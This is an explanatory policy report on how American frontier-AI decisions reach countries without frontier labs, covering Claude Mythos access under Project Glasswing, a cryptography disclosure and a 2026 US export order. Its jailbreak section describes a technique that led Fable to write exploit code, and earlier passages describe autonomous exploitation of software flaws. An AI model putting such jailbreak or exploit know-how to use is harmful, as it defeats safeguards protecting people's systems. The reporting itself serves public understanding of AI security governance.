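# How frontier AI safety decisions reach countries with no frontier labs

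## Which countries have frontier labs, and which decisions reach the others

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training one takes so much money, talent and computing power that only a few companies can do it. As of late 2026, nearly all of these companies, called frontier labs, are American or Chinese.

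Most people who use OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude live outside the United States, where both companies are based. Almost 90 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users were outside the United States and Canada, according to Sensor Tower figures in The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the total has since passed one billion. In September 2025, Anthropic put the share of Claude's consumer use outside the United States at nearly 80 percent.

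The labs try to keep these models safe by deciding who may use them, what the models will refuse to do, how to test them and where to run them. The labs' home governments increasingly take part in these decisions. A hospital in Manila or a bank in Lagos then has to work with the results, though the governments of the Philippines and Nigeria usually had no part in the decisions.

### Who trains frontier models

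The three leading labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are American. China has more developers, and their rankings change more often; *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a rotating group of dozens in China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are probably the best known Chinese developers abroad.

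How far Chinese labs trail American ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one capability index, found that every model at the top of that index from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang estimates that the American lead is six to nine months and that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

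By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported. Both findings can mostly be true, because a percentage measures the difference between two scores on one day, while a lag in months measures how long the trailing country takes to reach a score the leader already has. When labs release better models every few months, a small difference in score can go with half a year's delay. But the AI Index also says that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, which conflicts with Epoch's index, where that never happened.

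On the strictest reading, then, only the United States has frontier labs. The better reason for counting China is that its labs give away many of their strongest models. These models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model), run them on their own machines and alter them. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. A ministry that loses access to an American model will quite likely turn to a Chinese one, and the model it downloads will come with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's decisions about what it should say or refuse.

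Cai and Guan (2026) point out in *The Differentiated Global South*, a Fudan University report on developing countries and AI, that developers who call their open-weight models "open source" mostly withhold the training data and technical specifications. A country can adapt such a model but cannot independently audit it. Cai and Guan add that it cannot substantively change the model's core behaviour either, which seems too strong, since a modest amount of further training can remove many refusals. It is harder to dispute their point that fine-tuning and running these models takes specialised chips and skilled staff, which many countries are short of.

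Britain is hard to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and does much of its research there, but Google has owned it since 2014, Wang lists it among the American labs, and Epoch's database lists a recent Gemini model under the United States. It makes most sense to ask who can give the company orders. The British government can regulate DeepMind's London office, but a company in California decides whether Gemini launches in Brazil, and Washington has legal powers over that company that London lacks.

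Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto are hard to class as frontier labs because of their models' capability. Both train their own large models, Mistral for general use and Cohere mainly for businesses, but neither has ever held the top place on Epoch's index. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and business, which limits its independence.

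By number of models, South Korea has the best claim to a frontier lab after the United States and China. Epoch's list of notable models for 2025 includes eight from South Korea, 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to Korean government figures reported by Brookings. The list includes many models below the frontier, though, and Brookings judges that the Korean models are not on par with the best American and Chinese systems. Japan is further from the frontier. Its main national project, Noetra, is building models for robots and industry, with a first general model due around fiscal year 2028. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American law.

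Only two countries have frontier labs. Among the others, Britain, France, Canada, South Korea and Japan have far more money and expertise to bargain with than most.

### Release, filtering, testing and the siting of compute

Four kinds of decision by the labs and their governments do most to shape what everyone else gets.

A lab's executives decide when to release a model, in which countries, to which customers, and whether as a paid service or a download. Some countries are left out, and OpenAI omits the places where it does not operate from its maps of ChatGPT use. People abroad first notice a release decision when they try to sign up or when software that had been working returns an error, and their governments may well learn of it from the news.

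Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's filing for a stock-market listing, describes who will control it. A trust of financially disinterested trustees will elect a majority of the directors. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, so on those matters the founders could outvote a foreign state that bought ordinary shares. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Foreign users surely belong to that group, but the obligation gives them no vote.

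A developer cannot reverse the release of an open-weight model, because neither it nor its government can switch off a copy already on a server in Nairobi.

Alignment is the work of getting a model to follow chosen values and rules, including rules about what to refuse. A safety filter is any mechanism that stops a model from answering. Developers train some filters into the model itself and add others around it, typically a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that scores requests and answers for danger and blocks those above a set threshold. Company staff choose the rules, the training examples and the threshold. A stricter threshold stops more people who want help making a weapon, but it also stops more biology students, an error called over-refusal.

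Individual users feel the classifier's effects first, in the middle of a task. When a foreign company builds a product on an American model, the classifier applies to all its customers, and the company often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from the classifier around it. With an open-weight model, the company can leave out the classifier, for better or worse.

**Safety testing.** Before release, a lab's staff test whether a model helps with dangerous tasks, deceives its users or complies with jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get past its filters. A government testing body, often called an AI safety institute, sometimes takes part. The lab then reports the results in a document called a system card. The lab makes most of the choices about which dangers to test for and in which languages.

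Testing is the hardest of the four to see from abroad, because a missing test has no visible effect until something goes wrong. A user who gets a dangerous answer in Burmese has no reason to connect it to a testing plan written months earlier in San Francisco. The languages covered by testing matter more each year. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest since July 2023.

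**Siting of compute.** Labs and cloud companies choose data centre sites for cheap power, available land and nearby customers. The American government also influences the choice, because most of the best AI chips are American designs and it decides which foreigners may buy them. According to Brookings, its rules even cover some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology. The host country controls the land, electricity and permits, which gives it a role in this decision that it lacks in the other three.

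Decisions about where chips and data centres go affect foreign companies and governments first, sometimes years before they affect users, as when a chip order needs a licence or an investor picks the country next door. Data centres are now very unevenly distributed. Cai and Guan cite a directory that lists over 4,438 in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. These counts ignore the size of the buildings and whether they hold AI chips, but better data would be unlikely to reverse the imbalance. Large markets do attract some building. OpenAI has said that it will be the first customer of the Tata group's new data-centre business in India, starting with a planned 100 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026).

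### How a decision crosses a border

Some of these decisions reach other countries as company policy, such as OpenAI's choice of where to operate. Others begin as orders from the home government, and some effects are technical accidents. A single episode can combine these causes. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

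The remedy depends on whether the cause is a company policy, a government order or a technical accident. A company can change its own policy if a customer or regulator persuades it to. It cannot waive a government order, so a foreign government has to take that up with Washington or Beijing. Nobody chose a technical accident, so there is nobody to lobby, and it may go unnoticed for a long time, particularly if it affects people who write in a language that nobody at the lab reads. Once someone notices it, it may be the easiest of the three to fix, since nobody is defending it.

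People abroad can find it hard to tell company policy from government orders. Governments can press companies privately, and a lab that withholds a model at an official's request looks much like one that does so out of its own caution.

Very few of these decisions reach other countries through treaties. Cai and Guan observe that American influence on developing countries mostly comes through cloud platforms, paid access to models, chip supply chains and technical standards. China's comes through Huawei's and Alibaba's cloud services, open-weight models and cooperation schemes such as the Digital Silk Road. Unlike a treaty, a change to a cloud company's terms of service does not go before the parliaments of the countries it affects.

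### Degrees of influence

Outside countries are not powerless over these decisions, but "influence" covers several quite different things.

Consultation is the weakest form of influence, because a lab or its government can ask for a country's views and then ignore them. Cai and Guan write that developing countries have the most say in forums with high legitimacy but little binding force, such as the UN General Assembly, and the least in those that make binding decisions, such as export-control arrangements.

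A country has more influence if its regulator, court or ministry can block a product at home, or delay it until the company changes what local people get. The effect is limited to that country, which goes without the product in the meantime.

The strongest form of influence is changing what the developer does everywhere, and the effect on a third country shows whether this has happened. Suppose a Brazilian regulator wins a change to a chatbot's filter. If users in Kenya also get the new version, Brazil has changed the product worldwide rather than only exercising power at home. Brookings credits the European Union with something like this, arguing that access to its market has changed how large American technology companies behave.

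Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, lists what would give a country that kind of weight: scarce resources such as critical minerals or cheap energy, a market too big for suppliers to lose, and valuable local data. India looks strong on market size, since OpenAI's head there, Prabhjeet Singh, ranks it first in the world by weekly ChatGPT users.

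But Singh also said the company's challenge was turning those users into paying subscribers, EconoTimes reported, and users who do not pay give a country less bargaining power than their number suggests. Only about five percent of ChatGPT's users worldwide pay for a subscription, and advertising is unlikely to make up the difference outside rich countries, according to The Decoder. It compares ChatGPT with Pinterest, which earns $7.64 from the average user in the United States and 21 cents from the average user elsewhere. The Stanford memo also warns that a country might be able to threaten a supplier only once before the supplier finds a way to do without that country.

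## Claude Mythos Preview: who got restricted access in spring 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public. Mythos is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their own code before attackers had anything comparable. On 2 June it admitted about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic alone decided which of the world's banks, power grids and governments could check their systems with the best tool available.

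### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of testing, the company's staff used Mythos to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. Mythos did nearly all of this without human guidance.

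Anthropic worried that criminals or hostile states could do the same. It did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block dangerous uses of the model while allowing defensive ones, which is hard because both begin with the same work.

Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool. It reported that Mythos's hacking abilities emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). Any lab whose models get better at coding can therefore expect something similar, so one company's restraint can protect people only for a limited time. OpenAI announced cybersecurity models with broadly similar capabilities shortly after Mythos. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to reach this level within six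 to 12 months, and some of them might release their models without safeguards.

### How it chose partners

All eleven launch partners that Anthropic named in April are based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Britain's AI Security Institute got access for testing.

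Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose the partners it added in June mainly by how much harm an attack on their code would cause. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners were vendors whose software other organisations and governments rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, a sensible condition, since an intruder in a partner's network might otherwise use it too. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, but it mentioned no other government as a collaborator.

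These criteria favour global suppliers and large countries. South Africa has a little over 60 million people, so an attack on a bank that serves only South Africans could not directly affect 100 million. Only four African countries have that many inhabitants. The 100 million figure was an estimate for most partners, not a formal minimum, but a payment system that all of Rwanda depends on would still look small beside an international one. The security requirements probably have a similar effect, because the institutions with the weakest defences have the most to gain from help but are the least likely to qualify for it.

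Anthropic did not publish the names of the new partners or their countries. The Financial Times identified 14 countries, listed in Business Today (2026). Eight are in Europe (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland), and the other six are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. ComplexDiscovery describes them as largely US allies and partner democracies. India is the only one that is not rich. None is in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia or the Middle East, but the list is probably missing at least one country, since Anthropic said there were more than 15 and these 14 plus the United States make only 15.

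A country's place on the list is also weak evidence of what its government got. Free Press Journal reported that the newcomers included the financial messaging network Swift and the settlement platform Euroclear, both of which have their headquarters in Belgium, as does NATO. Belgium may well be on the list because of these organizations, without any Belgian ministry having asked for access. Japan's case is clearer because its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the government itself and several Japanese financial institutions had gained access, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency was also due to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

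### Banks and regulators on the outside

Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by customer numbers, formally applied for early access. Its chief executive, Graham Lee, told the South African news site TechCentral in April that the application had cleared a first hurdle with Amazon Web Services and that the bank was now talking directly to Anthropic. Lee was struck by Mythos's ability to find several weaknesses that can be combined and then automate an attack on them. He said banks used to have months to install a fix, then weeks, and that the time was still shrinking.

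Lee nevertheless praised the restriction because it gave defenders a lead, whereas in the past attackers and defenders had tended to get new tools at about the same time. Standard Bank, another large South African bank, also supported a limited release and was relying on security suppliers that were already testing such models. The South African Reserve Bank said only that it was monitoring developments. South Africa was not among the countries named in June, but without a full list of partners, the outcome of Capitec's application is unclear.

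The most prominent complaint about access came from Germany, a rich country. Joachim Nagel, president of its central bank, the Bundesbank, said that all institutions should be able to use Mythos, to keep competition fair and reduce the risk of misuse. In the United States, some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan Chase had received an unfair advantage.

Retail Banker International reported that India's central bank consulted foreign regulators, domestic lenders and government officials about the risks, and considered approaching Anthropic directly. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main retail payment systems, sought early access together with a few banks. One obstacle was that Mythos ran on tightly controlled servers in the United States, which made it hard to test on Indian data. So even an institution that Anthropic admits may have to choose between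 using the model and keeping sensitive data in its own country.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the G20 economies. He asked Anthropic to brief the board's members on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the global financial system, and Anthropic was set to do so in May, according to TechCentral. South Africa's central bank and treasury stood to learn something from the briefing because the country has a seat on the board, but it is the only African member. A central bank can learn from a briefing what kind of danger to expect, but it can't use one to check its own country's systems.

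It is hard to tell how much this pressure worked. Germany, India and Japan had no known access in April and had some by June. But Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted the project to grow, and Reuters had reported in April that European banks would get the model. Requests from large economies may have affected the order of admission more than the decision to expand.

### Whether a head start for some protects the rest

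If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone on 7 April, a bank in Accra and a criminal gang would have got it on the same day. The gang would have needed only one flaw that worked, while the bank, probably with a small security team, would have had to find and close as many as it could. Because neither got access, the bank was safer than it would have been under a general release. In the post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, independent software developer Willison (2026) also judged the restriction necessary.

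Anthropic could have admitted more organisations from poorer countries without releasing the model to the public, and those left out can reasonably complain about its choice not to. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) describes a difference in timing, in which some get early access and time to prepare while others have to manage the consequences afterwards. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but its programme had only about 200.

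Widening access also adds risk, because each new partner is another place from which the model could leak to an attacker. The first 50 partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws within weeks, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and fixing them. Another hundred banks scanning the same operating systems would mostly have found the same flaws and sent duplicate reports to the same overworked maintainers.

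Anthropic's reply to the charge of exclusion is strongest for browsers, phones and cloud services, where it seems largely right. Anthropic wrote that its new partners are based in more than 15 countries, but that most of them provide critical infrastructure to many more. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, customers everywhere get the fix. A phone in Lima that updates itself overnight benefits as much as one in Chicago, and its owner needs no access to Mythos.

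It is weaker for software that somebody has to update by hand. In May 2017 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread to over 200,000 computers around the world and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had published a fix about two months earlier. The worm infected machines where nobody had installed the fix, or whose version of Windows was too old to receive it.

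Publishing a fix can increase the risk to institutions that are slow to install it. An attacker can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, then look for machines that still have it. AI speeds up both steps. Adrian and colleagues warn that institutions in emerging and developing economies may lag in installing fixes because they have too few staff and weaker security routines, which increases their exposure in the short term. When a programme produces thousands of fixes in a few months, the slowest institutions have to install each one before attackers exploit the flaw.

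Many institutions also run software that no Glasswing partner maintains. Adrian and colleagues note that banks in poorer countries rely more on small suppliers for custom-built applications, and that these suppliers can be slower with fixes. They consider AI's lower effectiveness against custom systems a mitigating factor. This offers little reassurance, since they also write that advanced models can exploit old and specialised code in programming languages that few human attackers know.

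FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, written for organisations that provide financial services to poor people, describes a July 2024 ransomware attack on a technology provider for small banks in rural India. Customers of nearly 300 institutions could not make digital payments or withdraw cash. Giving the provider access to Mythos would be better than training 300 small banks to use it, because it would protect all of them at once. It would also fit Anthropic's preference for vendors, but an attack on a company of that size might never affect close to 100 million people.

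Supervisors in many poorer countries are badly placed to fill the gap. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), an IMF survey of 51 emerging and developing economies found that 56 percent of central banks or supervisory authorities had no national cybersecurity strategy for the financial sector. That figure is more than three years old, and some countries have surely improved since. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that, in the longer term, most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their security. It argues that offering an American or Chinese company data or energy in return for access might help a country, but would not guarantee it the best models in a crisis. The June export-control directive supported this argument. After Anthropic suspended the newer Mythos 5 to comply, the US government at first restored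 access only for selected American organisations, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

Better evidence could settle much of the argument over Anthropic's reply. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the flaws that partners had fixed, but a count of fixes would not show where people installed them. Researchers who scan the internet can often see which version of a program a server is running. For a set of flaws that Glasswing partners had found and published, they could measure what share of servers in Kenya, Peru and Germany had the repaired version after 30, 60 and 90 days. Similar shares would support Anthropic's reply. If Kenya's servers lagged badly, the head start would have protected Germans more than Kenyans. The worst result would be a rise in successful attacks on those flaws in the slower countries.

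Such scans would miss banks' internal systems, where much of the old software sits. Central banks could partly make up for this by asking the lenders they supervise how long they took to install particular fixes. The comparison should also include flaws that people found without Mythos, because poorer countries may have been just as slow before 2026. In that case Glasswing would not have created the gap, although many new fixes arriving at once could still widen it.

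Anthropic has since loosened the restriction. On 6 October, six months after the first announcement and a little before the earliest date by which it had expected many rivals to catch up, it moved the Glasswing members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Security teams can apply for the program's three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. A bank in Lagos can now apply, but it must still meet Anthropic's conditions. After the free credits ran out, the original Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, and scanning a large body of old code at those prices is a serious expense for a small lender.

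### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

Outsiders lacked a tool under Glasswing and a piece of information in December 2026, when the US government had a much larger part in deciding who received that information.

Anthropic had already used Mythos to study cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. In July it published two results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other improved attacks on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them posed little risk, and cryptographers everywhere could read the details.

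The later discoveries concerned cryptography that people do use. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which are replacement methods designed to resist future quantum computers.

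Three days earlier, US agencies had announced that AI companies had made such discoveries, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new methods (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms, and referred to the NSA questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

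Even Britain, a close US intelligence ally with its own AI testing institute, learned about two private companies' work from the US government, a channel most countries don't have.

There is a good case for secrecy here. One vendor can repair a software bug, but a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method means everyone who uses it has to replace it, which takes years. Publishing the attack before then would help anyone who wanted to read other people's traffic. The post-quantum standards are public, so a central bank in Ghana can adopt them without knowing which older method is broken.

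A government without a briefing can't easily judge how fast to move or what to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, are bringing their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain, which also received a briefing, kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. A government that wasn't briefed has to guess which example is better to follow. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That should reassure people with bank accounts more than it reassures a foreign ministry, because the governments that might read the ministry's messages are the ones that could use such a weakness.

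Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, argues in the post *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that official silence has left people relying on hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both of the main methods behind today's web encryption were affected. Others inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem lay in one of them, elliptic-curve cryptography. Soghoian fears that a rushed replacement could break important systems, and wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew, a question that matters more outside the United States because the agency's job includes intercepting foreign communications as well as protecting American ones.

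Soghoian adds that Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had shut down the labs' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any work that continued, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. Under such rules, the companies would have to report to Washington first instead of choosing to, and they probably could not warn another government at the same time.

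## The June 2026 US order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, Anthropic decided which organisations abroad could use its strongest models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep its two newest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national, and within hours nobody anywhere could use either. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. The US government has remained involved in deciding who gets the strongest American models, and organisations outside the United States have tended to get them later than American ones.

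### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strictest safeguards Anthropic had ever put on a model. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, already Saturday in Nairobi. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order to suspend access covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, and the department gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

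On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter that cleared Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners". More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). All were American, but their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Fable 5 remained switched off. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

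Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored the model for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. A bank in Tokyo could therefore still be without Mythos 5 even when no export control blocked its access.

### How export law came to cover a chatbot

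The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Under the deemed-export rule, the law also covers sharing such information with a foreigner inside the United States, so an export rule can apply to people based on their nationality, wherever they are. For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled technology to an Indian colleague, that legally counts as an export to India.

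The department usually publishes a draft of such rules and invites comments, including from foreign companies and governments. It can skip this step by sending an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once and tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Officials had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The June letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos.

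The department cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department applied this regulation to every foreigner regardless of country or purpose, including, for example, a hospital in Ghana. Mayer Brown accepts that there was a factual basis for worrying about those intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation so broadly.

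It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. Customers receive only text, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department could already control remote access.

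Rozenshtein still finds the legal theory plausible on its face. Some of the models' output, such as working attack code, might itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking such output, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch it, which the two sides disputed.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. The suit was still pending when the department lifted the controls by agreement, which left the department free to use the same legal theory against another model.

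### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not tell which ones were foreign. An online service typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, none of which shows nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off an American in Lagos and let in a Nigerian student in Texas, whom the order covered. Even a passport check would have wrongly blocked some permanent residents of the United States, whom export law generally treats like citizens. Many people also use the models through other companies' products, so Anthropic never deals with them directly.

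It probably helped people abroad that the shutdown also cut American companies off from Fable, because those companies had much more influence in Washington than a software firm in Jakarta. If Anthropic had already been checking customers' nationality, the government could have kept Fable from foreigners for months while American customers kept using it. Something similar happened with Mythos 5 after 26 June, once the government had a list of approved American organisations. Labs now check the identity of customers who want their strongest cybersecurity tools, for good reasons, but those checks would also make the next nationality ban easier to enforce.

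### The argument about the jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of compute, had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Rozenshtein relays the government's side from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He presented the order as a reluctant last resort.

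Anthropic described a much more limited technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable identified some vulnerabilities this way, and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit what it had found. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

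This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but outsiders can check much of it by running the same tasks on the other models. The government published no evidence for its more serious version. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The Kimi result matters most outside the United States. If a Chinese model could do the same thing, other users lost a good deal under an order that did very little to keep the capability from a hostile government.

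In the department's defence, officials had to act before anyone had done these comparisons. They knew that earlier Mythos models could break into most widely used software, and one hole in the safeguards might have led to others. That could perhaps justify a pause of a few days. It is harder to see why it justified more than two weeks, or a rule that placed the same restrictions on a British tester as on a Russian spy.

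Anthropic's broader objection was that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release by any lab. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process, set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. Critics also suspected that the administration held a grudge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. Foreign customers had even less information to judge by, and could do nothing about the order whatever its motive.

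### What Anthropic promised, and to whom

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the US government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

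Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. It promised designated government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that the partners could test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks and to share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It offered its own staff and a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique, but the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

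Anthropic made all these promises to the US government and announced no matching ones to anyone else, although most of Claude's consumer use is outside the United States. The new classifier applied to users everywhere, so a programmer in Hanoi got back a slightly more restrictive Fable on terms that Anthropic and a US government department had agreed.

### Reactions abroad

Most customers probably lost little directly. Few companies can have built much on Fable, which had been on sale for three days, and older Claude models still worked. Security teams that had just received Mythos 5 or were expecting it lost more, and the EU lost the Mythos access that Anthropic had offered it days earlier. Governments were alarmed that Washington could do this overnight and without warning.

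European lawmakers talked of a "kill switch", and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the damage with the aftermath of Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary at the time, recalls that foreign customers started looking for alternatives to American technology and that distrust outlasted the Obama administration's reforms. But American cloud companies kept most of the European market after 2013, even though European courts twice struck down the arrangements for sending personal data across the Atlantic.

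Governments outside Europe also wanted a say. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should take part in designing such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The Emirates can expect to be heard because they have capital and energy that American labs want. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, published in the Indian newsletter Technopolitik, Reddy argued that within weeks of setting up a voluntary review system, Washington had used it to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. This conflates the voluntary review with the order against Anthropic, which rested on export law and left the company no choice. The distinction makes little practical difference, though, to an Indian company waiting for access.

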